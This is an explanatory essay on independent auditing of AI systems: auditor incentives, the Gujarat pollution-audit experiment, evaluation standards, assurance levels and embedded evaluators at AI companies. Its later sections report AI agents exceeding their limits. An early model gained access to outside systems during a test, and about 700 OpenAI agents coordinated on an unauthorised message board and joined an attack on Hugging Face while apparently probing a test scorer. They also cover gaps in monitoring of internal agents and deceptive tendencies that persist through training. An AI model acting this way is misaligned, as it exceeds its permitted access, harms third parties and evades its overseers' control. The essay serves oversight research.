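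The specification is a good place to start because many shared errors begin there. Before reading the data scientists' version of the lending rules, the bank's validators could ask loan officers what the rules are for. They might then notice that "the past year" has two meanings. If the reviewer is an AI, the bank could give it the loan officers' own examples and leave out the first model's explanation of its code, since that explanation could lead it to repeat the same mistake.

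Validators with different data can find faults that they couldn't find by checking the old records more carefully. The 20,000 old applications include only people the bank lent money to. If the validators could learn how some of the refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, they could test the model on people the builders never saw. Two reviewers who use only the 20,000 applications would both miss the model's errors on refused applicants, even if their methods differ.

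Separate tools help for a similar reason, as with the data-cleaning script that dropped every loan repaid late. The Shuttle checkers had their own programs for analysing code. They also averaged about 15 years' experience in aviation electronics and software, so they did not need the developers to tell them what mattered. For the loan model, a debt collector with ten years' experience might be a more useful addition than a fourth statistician, even if the collector found fewer faults overall.

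The bank could also measure the overlap by planting known faults in a copy of the system. Suppose it plants 50, and the builders and validators each miss ten. If two of the missed faults are the same, the teams' errors are roughly independent. If six are the same, the correlation is 0.5. The bank could run the same trial with an AI reviewer before deciding whether to rely on it. Either trial would probably give too optimistic a result, because the bank can plant only the kinds of fault that its staff have already thought of.

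## Does an auditor paid by the builder stay independent?

A company usually chooses and pays its outside auditor and decides whether to rehire it, so an auditor who wants the work has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment in India, where researchers changed who chose and paid pollution auditors, then sent other people to repeat the auditors' measurements.

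### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the later experiment hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution board.

The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

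For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution board on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 in the usual one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter earned $700 per audit and the most accurate half earned $1,050.

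Near the end, the researchers also sent people to repeat readings at plants in the usual system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but according to the repeat readings, 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors had placed most of their figures just below the limit.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
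| Repeat particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The new system removed about four-fifths of the false reports. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from better auditors volunteering for the new system.

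Average pollution at plants in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1 per cent of readings. The share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. The reductions seem to have come mostly from the dirtiest plants, for which the board reserved its harshest penalties. According to 3ie, which helped to fund the study, the board responded to the findings by changing its rules to make audits independent.

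### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the new system got all the parts at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract clients even with occasional repeat checks. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. And if the fee did not cover a proper audit, even a randomly assigned auditor could not afford to do one.

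The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution jumped in the new system at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, but not in the usual system. Auditors in the usual system also seemed to report more accurately after someone had repeated their readings at another plant. The researchers did not randomise either comparison, so something else might explain the differences.

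Random checks deter cheating best when an auditor does a lot of work. If inspectors repeat each reading with a probability of 20 per cent, someone who falsifies ten readings has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89 per cent chance of having at least one repeated. At the same rate, an AI auditor who completes only two audits a year would have a 36 per cent chance of having at least one repeated that year. The most advanced models have few developers, so an inspector would probably have to repeat part of every audit.

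A pollution reading is also easier to check than a judgement about AI. Two teams who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. A second evaluator could likewise rerun the loan model on the 20,000 old applications and see whether 3.1 per cent of the approved applicants defaulted. But if two auditors disagreed about whether a year of repayments was enough evidence for a five-year loan, neither would have falsified anything, and it would be hard to base anyone's pay on who was right.

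The experiment also depended on a regulator that acted on reports. In the year before it began, the board had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants that later submitted audits. More truthful audits might have had much less effect if the board had ignored them. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries. For AI, the experiment is good evidence that certificates and the threat of being struck off may not keep auditors honest when clients choose and pay them, but weaker evidence that the same reform would remove four-fifths of the errors in AI audits.

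### How an honest auditor can become biased

Many of the auditors in Gujarat must have known their figures were false. An auditor can also favour a client without knowing it. Suppose the loan model's vendor hires an auditor, who finds that 12 per cent of seasonal workers defaulted. The vendor says the harvest was unusually bad that year. The auditor finds this plausible and moves on. If the vendor's rival had paid for the audit, the same person might have asked for another year's data.

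Small differences of this kind can add up. Suppose an audit raises 20 doubtful points, and an auditor with no stake in the result would report ten of them. An auditor who gives the client a little more benefit of the doubt might report only eight. A reviewer who examined either of the two extra omissions on its own would find it defensible.

Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman called this process "moral seduction" in a 2006 article on auditor independence. In their theory, professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Kalkar and colleagues, who cite the article, add that bias can affect what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it. Bazerman and others had earlier suggested that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

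The Gujarat results suggest that this view is too pessimistic about auditing in general, since the same firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed. But auditors can stop inventing numbers more easily than they can stop believing a client's explanations, so the experiment is weaker evidence about unintentional bias.

Credit ratings are a closer comparison, because they depend on judgement. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. This fits the idea that fees affect judgement, but it cannot show whether the analysts knew they were being generous.

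Threats do little to correct a bias that the auditor is unaware of. Preregistering the evaluation, as builders can do with their own tests, may help more, and Kalkar and colleagues recommend it. The loan model's auditor would then have to decide, before hearing about the harvest, how many years of data to demand. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work to test whether they are as careful when they don't know that someone is checking.

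### What AI evaluators depend on

An AI evaluator who takes no fee from a developer can still need its goodwill, because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, access to future models depends on a cooperative relationship. This may discourage evaluators from publishing findings that could lead the developer to withdraw access. Evaluators who study the most advanced models have only a few companies to turn to, whereas a financial auditor who loses one client can look for another with similar accounts.

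Evaluators may also need computing power and money from the companies they assess. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa and distinguished control over an evaluation's design from control over the computers, funding and model access needed to carry it out. In one project, an African research community designed the Uhura benchmark and used it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits for the tests, and several of the benchmark's co-authors were affiliated with a model provider.

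In the projects Adan and colleagues studied, African teams that designed an evaluation but didn't control its resources had partial independence at most. The two teams with high independence controlled both the design and the resources. One used a foundation grant to rent computing power, and the other relied mainly on its university's own machines. This pattern follows partly from how the researchers define independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test. They do not show that any evaluator softened a finding to keep free credits.

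They found a similar division among government institutes, which developers do not pay. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute designed tests involving fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran any models. Singapore and the United Kingdom, which led the exercise, ran Kenya's tests and supplied the scoring tools. There is no record that Canada ran models in these exercises either, so national wealth does not fully explain the division. An institute that relies on others to run its tests would struggle to repeat a result it doubted.

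Owning shares in a developer creates a more familiar conflict of interest. If an expert holds $400,000 of shares and a critical report would lower their price by 5 per cent, publishing it would cost the expert $20,000. Former employees of a private company may have no quick way to sell their shares. Experts can also own part of a developer through an index fund, but a single report would then usually cost them very little.

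People also move between developers and evaluators. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI before founding an institute that promotes outside audits and works on standards for them. Someone with that background knows where a developer's problems are likely to be. But former employees may be reluctant to criticise old colleagues, and an evaluator who hopes to join a developer may not want to annoy it. Kalkar and colleagues cite concerns about "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff. Even evaluators who own no shares in a developer may overlook the same risks as its staff if they share friends and ideas about AI.

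A developer could use a confidentiality agreement to hide that an evaluator had only three days or could not test a particular version. Sometimes the public does not learn who the evaluator was.

### What AEF-1 requires

Evaluators have begun to agree on minimum terms. Eight organisations, including METR, RAND and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. The same month, it published AEF-1, a standard for independent third-party evaluations.

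Under the AEF-1 standard, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, payment must not depend on the result, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Evaluators should choose their own methods and criteria rather than just confirm the developer's. The standard also covers disclosure of who did the evaluation, what they examined, and any limits on access or publication. Adan and colleagues add that evaluators need enough time and computing power to explore, and must at least be able to ask the model any question.

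AEF-1 is stricter about share ownership than Brundage and colleagues, whose ban covers only lead auditors. Under AEF-1, according to Kalkar and colleagues, people should stay out of the evaluation if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in the company. This seems right for anyone whose judgement affects the conclusion. Where experts are very scarce, a shareholder could still answer narrow technical questions for the team.

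AEF-1 deals best with confidentiality. A reader who learns that the loan model's auditor could not examine its training data knows to put less trust in a favourable report. Disclosing a financial conflict is less useful, because readers cannot tell how much the conflict affected the result.

AEF-1 does less to protect future access. Adan and colleagues note that it applies to a particular evaluation and presupposes an evaluator who already has enough access. A developer could meet every condition this year and, after a critical report, invite a different evaluator next year. None of the eight African projects with an African evaluator had documented all of the minimum conditions. Few academic evaluations anywhere would meet that test, so this result reflects how demanding the standard is more than the quality of those projects.

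### Limits on income and job moves

In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's annual fees. These limits would be hard to apply to frontier AI. An auditor with five clients paying equal fees gets 20 per cent of its fees from each. It would need seven such clients to keep each below 15 per cent, and eleven to keep each below 10 per cent. Brundage and colleagues therefore think the limit may have to be higher, though an auditor could also take on other kinds of client.

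Even a strict limit on income from any one client might not achieve much. In Gujarat, an audit team could take up to 15 plants a year, so a team with 15 clients paying equal fees would have earned less than 7 per cent of those fees from each. False reports were common anyway. An income limit makes it easier for an auditor to stand up to one company, because the auditor can afford to lose its fees. But companies can still prefer lenient auditors, so a reputation for strictness might put off all the other clients.

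Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to keep their audits separate from consulting. Otherwise the loan model's auditor might approve the model in the hope of later winning a larger contract to improve it. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid evaluators to sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, which is a clearer rule and easier to enforce.

A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. If an auditor could not join the developer for two years, the prospect of a job there would probably have less influence on the audit. But a long wait would exclude many of the few people who understand these systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could instead work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. They admit that a lead auditor might act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the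 work, which is one reason for making the lead auditor sign the findings. Cooling-off periods also don't reduce the influence of friendships or of access to the next model.

### Who else could pay

The company being audited does not have to pay the auditor directly. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives but do not recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

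| Who pays | Why auditors might be less lenient | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk it covers | Insurers have little reason to investigate losses they do not cover |
| Business customers | Customers suffer if the product fails | Many customers may pay for the same audit, and none may have enough access |
| A voluntary trust | The company sets the money aside in advance | The company may refuse to add more |
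| A common fund from compulsory fees | The company cannot withhold the fee or choose the auditor | Auditors may try to please the fund's managers, and the company still holds the model |

An insurer wants accurate information, so it would pay for a better audit than the vendor might choose, but perhaps not for one good enough to protect the applicants, because the policy limits its losses. Suppose a fault in the loan model could cause $500 million of harm and the vendor's policy pays out at most $50 million. If there is a 2 per cent chance of the fault, the insurer's expected loss is $1 million, while the total expected loss is $10 million.

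Customers have a more direct interest. A small bank could choose an auditor for the loan model and require the vendor, as a condition of the sale, to give the auditor access. A large bank could probably insist on this, but the vendor might turn down a small one and sell to somebody else. If 40 banks used the model, it would make sense for them to share the cost of the audit.

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's decisions on users' posts, shows how a voluntary trust can work. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, and board members have contracts with the trust rather than with Meta. Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still depends on Meta to add money from time to time.

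They prefer a common fund. A law would require AI companies to pay fees into it, and an administrator would collect the money and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan, and a committee would choose among the qualified bidders. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but it could not choose a replacement. Evaluators would be paid when they completed agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for finding more faults, since a bonus would give them a reason to exaggerate.

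This resembles the Gujarat system, but with competitive selection instead of random assignment and without pay for accuracy. In some cases, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already appoint an expert to review a firm and make the firm pay, so the firm funds the review without choosing the reviewer. *Tech Policy Press*'s "A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI" uses a different model, Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began by inspecting steam boilers. It urges governments to set up trusted institutions before a disaster forces them to.

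A common fund deals well with fees and with companies shopping for a lenient auditor, but it does not guarantee evaluators access. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore add a body with the power to settle access disputes. They would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not get a favourable report by withholding documents. The fund's managers would also have a lot of power over evaluators, who might avoid conclusions that the managers or the government disliked. Publishing the selection rules and requiring outside approval of the budget would help.

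American policy has not moved this way. Even in Illinois, each developer will hire its own auditor. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the leading AI companies and the Trump administration have endorsed a "voluntary accord" that continues self-regulation.

### Who checks the auditors

The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues take the board as their model, but listed companies still choose and pay the auditors it inspects. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

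Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. It would review a random sample of evaluations, as well as those with the most serious consequences and those that prompted credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense. An evaluator that failed seriously or repeatedly would get no new assignments and could lose its official status.

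Such a body could discover that the loan model's auditor never ran a test described in the report. It would have more trouble detecting that the auditor had reported eight doubtful points instead of ten. Even a repeat audit might miss this if the vendor had hired both auditors, because both might favor the vendor. Comparing many audits would reveal more. If auditors chosen by vendors reported eight points on average, and auditors randomly assigned to similar models reported ten, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the quality of the models.

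Nobody has run this experiment in AI. It would be difficult with only a handful of frontier developers, but there may be enough vendors of lending and recruitment software to run it on. A regulator could assign auditors to half of those vendors at random, pay those auditors from a common fund, and have other evaluators repeat some of the tests in both groups.

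## Is one examination before release enough?

Suppose the bank repairs its loan model, and its validators and an outside auditor approve it. Seasonal workers make up 5 per cent of the people the model approves, and 10 per cent of them default, compared with 2.5 per cent of everyone else. The overall default rate is 2.9 per cent, just within the bank's limit of 3 per cent. Then a fruit-packing plant opens nearby, and seasonal workers' share of approvals rises to 15 per cent. The overall rate becomes

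0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 2.5 = 3.6 per cent.

Nobody altered the model, and the checkers were right to approve it in May, but by autumn it breaks the bank's own limit.

### What a check before release can miss

AI systems also change because companies keep adjusting the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If each week brought a 5 per cent chance of a change that invalidated the conclusion, the conclusion would have a 51 per cent chance of still holding after 13 weeks and a 7 per cent chance after a year.

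Repeating the review helps, but less than one might expect if reviewers often miss things. Suppose a fault appears at a random time, reviews take place at intervals of T, and each has an independent chance q of finding the fault. The average wait until somebody finds it is

T/2 + T(1 − q)/q.

The first term is the average wait for the next review, and the second allows for reviews that miss the fault. If q is 40 per cent, the total average wait is 2T, or two years with annual reviews and six months with quarterly ones. The wait will be longer if the same reviewers keep making the same mistake.

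A check before release also comes too late to prevent harm that happens inside the company. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for signs of deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, long before release. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes one such case. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to other organisations' systems during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic did not discover this until August.

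Testing the finished model may also reveal less than testing earlier versions. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can show signs of deceptive behaviour partway through training and then stop showing them, even though the tendency remains. An evaluator who tests only the final version would have no reason to suspect this tendency.

Faults that checkers find late take a lot of work to repair, so people are tempted to excuse them. If the bank's validators notice only in late May that the data omits everyone the bank refused, somebody will probably suggest that the omission doesn't matter much. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety decisions, Mowshowitz says people should expect such rationalisations when a company is rushing to release a model. He wants companies to honour the limits they set in advance, even when they later think a particular breach shouldn't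 count.

### Why somebody still has to decide

Continuing review also has a weakness, because a reviewer who will be back next month can always postpone a decision by asking for another month's data. Suppose the validators report in July that 8 per cent of seasonal workers have missed a payment, and in August that 9 per cent have, and both times recommend further monitoring. The bank reads the reports and keeps using the model without anyone having decided that this is acceptable.

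At a final gate, by contrast, somebody must approve or refuse the system. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts that continuing access may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Findings can also arrive after the decision they concern. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The criticism could improve later reports, but Anthropic had been able to act on the original for three months.

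Approvals that expire can combine the two approaches. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when an assumption stops being true. The bank's approval could depend on seasonal workers remaining below a certain share of borrowers. If their share passed that level, the approval would lapse and the bank would need a new decision to keep using the model. Under continuing review alone, the bank could keep using the model until someone decided to stop.

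Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check by how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture in depth at regular intervals, because these change slowly. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and automated tools would continuously monitor changes in settings and model behavior.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits also differ in how much they can establish by the time they finish. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels, auditors see more and take less on trust.

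| Level | Access | What the auditors can establish | What they could still miss | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Risks elsewhere in the company; false or incomplete information from the company | Yes, the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in a system | Deception that the extra access does not expose | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
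| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions | Risks across all relevant systems and processes, with more confidence | Some serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check what lower levels take on trust | That the company has not deceived the auditors about anything important | Faults that neither the company nor the auditors recognise | No |

A basic audit would last a few weeks to a few months, but the time an auditor spends matters less than whether the auditor can check the company's claims. If the vendor of a loan model gave an auditor false repayment records, six months of careful analysis of those records would not reveal the problem, but an auditor who could take records directly from the vendor's computers might find it in a day.

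A high assurance level does not keep an audit's conclusions valid for longer. An AAL-4 audit could rule out deception in May and still provide no evidence about a model that the company altered in June.

### Outsiders working inside AI companies

In an embedded assessment, people from another organisation get much the same access as employees to an AI developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. METR carried out what Charnock and colleagues call the first such assessment of a frontier developer, at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). The employee found gaps in the monitoring, and Anthropic had closed some of them by the time METR described the exercise.

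According to METR (2026), none of the gaps severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic received a 26-page report on the exercise, but only some of METR's staff saw it, in redacted form. Most of the employee's colleagues therefore could not check the work.

The second assessment followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic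 behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI initially planned for the investigation to take two days. After METR questioned how OpenAI had compiled the data and later noted that it was incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all, and gave them a fuller set of records. They had about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

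OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine. It excluded a later break-in to its systems, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly access data from the relevant infrastructure. The investigators' findings are therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but they do not show that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

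### What the companies promised next

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with ongoing access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, as Charnock and colleagues note, which is a much weaker commitment.

Anthropic has started to do what Amodei promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was receiving employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, a biosecurity group.

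OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than an employee would. Each group gets the access OpenAI thinks its assessment needs. METR's first assessment, for example, covers one large training run, though METR can set its own priorities within it. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

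Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed of these arrangements, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. That is about 500 person-days, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face investigation.

| Assessment | People and time | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Some of the systems that monitor internal agents | Narrow scope; no published procedure for unresolved concerns |
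| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Three people for six days | Transcripts, agents' messages and OpenAI staff | OpenAI set the scope and could redact almost anything non-public |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people, ongoing | Offices, laptops and internal tools | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Access limited to the agreed questions; restrictions on publishing what employees say |

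All of this depends on the companies' consent. In September Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may also be more willing to invite evaluators when they expect a favourable result.

### Two meanings of "embedded"

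In the National Research Council's 1993 list, "embedded" was the least independent arrangement, in which checkers and developers had the same boss. In 2026 the word describes outsiders whom evaluators and AI companies present as an especially strong check.

In both arrangements, evaluators work alongside the builders and join their meetings and daily conversations, but today's embedded evaluators have a different employer. They most resemble IEEE's older "integrated" form, in which checkers have their own managers and budgets but lose some technical independence. Embedded evaluators probably lose some too, because an evaluator who learns how a monitoring system works from its builders may also learn their reasons for thinking it is good enough.

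Charnock and colleagues recognise that long-term closeness could threaten evaluators' independence. They suggest rotating evaluators or having the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings. These reviewers would need access to the evidence, which most METR staff did not have after the March exercise.

No embedded assessment of a frontier developer has lasted long enough to show whether evaluators become more lenient over time, but there is some evidence of a related pressure. METR acknowledges that during the Hugging Face investigation it was conscious that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It says this affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. Familiarity is unlikely to explain this, because the investigators had spent only six days at OpenAI. They needed companies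 to keep cooperating, and an evaluator working remotely would have had the same worry.

Other industries have long used resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator places at least two at each power plant, and the OCC keeps examiners at the largest banks. These inspectors work for the government and do not need an invitation, so their experience supports working on site more than it supports voluntary inspection at AI companies.

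### Terms that could protect evaluators

Evaluators need editorial control, or a company could give them close access and then make their report favourable by removing unfavourable findings. Under the Hugging Face agreement, METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR could say whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions, and it reported no important redactions beyond those it described in the text. It also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

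Anthropic offered better terms in October, saying that it could not veto publication and could require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of its model designs, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that this evidence was missing. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check whether METR interpreted the evidence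 correctly.

Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo about a fault, Apollo can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which should discourage unreasonable refusals, but readers will not learn what the employee said.

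Evaluators need access rights because they cannot report what the company never showed them. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as the company's own risk staff, and want the company to grant further requests unless it gives a specific reason for refusing. The Hugging Face investigators got their fuller data because OpenAI chose to cooperate. If they had had a right to that data, they would not have had to rely on OpenAI's goodwill and would have had less reason to worry about offending the company.

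Finally, evaluators need a way to raise concerns with someone who can act on them. METR's public account of the March exercise described no formal procedure for a case in which Anthropic refused to fix a fault. Anthropic did fix one within a day, but that does not show what would happen if it refused. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a named senior employee be responsible for the company's response, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. They recommend that evaluators go to the government in exceptional cases, though companies may not agree to this while assessments are voluntary.

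The route to a decision-maker seems the most neglected of these protections. Editorial control helps the public learn about a danger, perhaps months later, but a board could stop the company from using a model the day it learns of the danger. The board will do this only if it is willing to overrule the chief executive, so the route would be stronger if the board had agreed beforehand which findings would require a pause.

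### A schedule for the loan model

The bank can apply much of this to its loan model without keeping an auditor on site all year. Suppose it is a large lender, so an outside audit is worth the cost, and it plans to release the model on 1 June. The chief risk officer, who does not report to the head of lending, can block the release.

| When | Builders | Bank's own validators | Outside auditor | Decision |
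|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design, January | Write the specification and list weak points in the data | Ask loan officers what the rules mean; check whom the data leaves out | Agrees on access, publication and a contact on the board | Risk committee sets the limits, including 3 per cent for defaults |
| Building, February to April | Run automated tests after every change | Review the test plan and keep some test data hidden | Reads the records and asks about missing tests | Chief risk officer settles disputes |
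| Before release, May | Hand over a fixed version and stop changing it | Run the hidden test once and report results for each group of applicants | Repeats some tests and gives a conclusion on that version | Chief risk officer approves, restricts or refuses |
| After release, every week | Track applicants, approvals and missed payments | Receive the same figures directly | Can ask for them at any time | Approval lapses if a figure crosses its limit |
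| After release, every three months | Explain any changes | Review results and test whether repairs worked | Makes one unannounced visit during the year | Chief risk officer renews or withdraws approval |
| Every year, or after a major change | Hand over the new or current version | Repeat the affected checks | Carries out a new audit | Risk committee decides whether to continue |

The bank can calculate some of the limits before release. If s is seasonal workers' share of approvals, the overall default rate reaches 3 per cent when

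10s + 2.5(1 − s) = 3,

which gives s = 6.7 per cent. The bank could set the limit at 6 per cent, so that it has time to respond. It would see the change within weeks of the packing plant opening, long before enough borrowers had defaulted to reveal the problem. The default rates in the formula could change too, so the validators would also watch for people who missed their first or second payment.

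Mistaken refusals never show up as defaults, so they need a different check. The bank could offer small loans to a random 1 per cent of the people it refused. If the model refused 10,000 people a year, the bank would make 100 loans. At $1,000 each, it would lose $20,000 if a fifth of the borrowers repaid nothing. If seasonal workers in this group repaid about as well as the people the model approved, the validators would have a reason to question the refusals.

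The bank can keep lending when an approval lapses. Loan officers could decide seasonal workers' applications themselves while the validators investigate, and the model could continue to score everyone else. The chief risk officer would have 30 days to approve the model again, with or without restrictions. If the 30 days passed without a decision, the bank would stop using the model.
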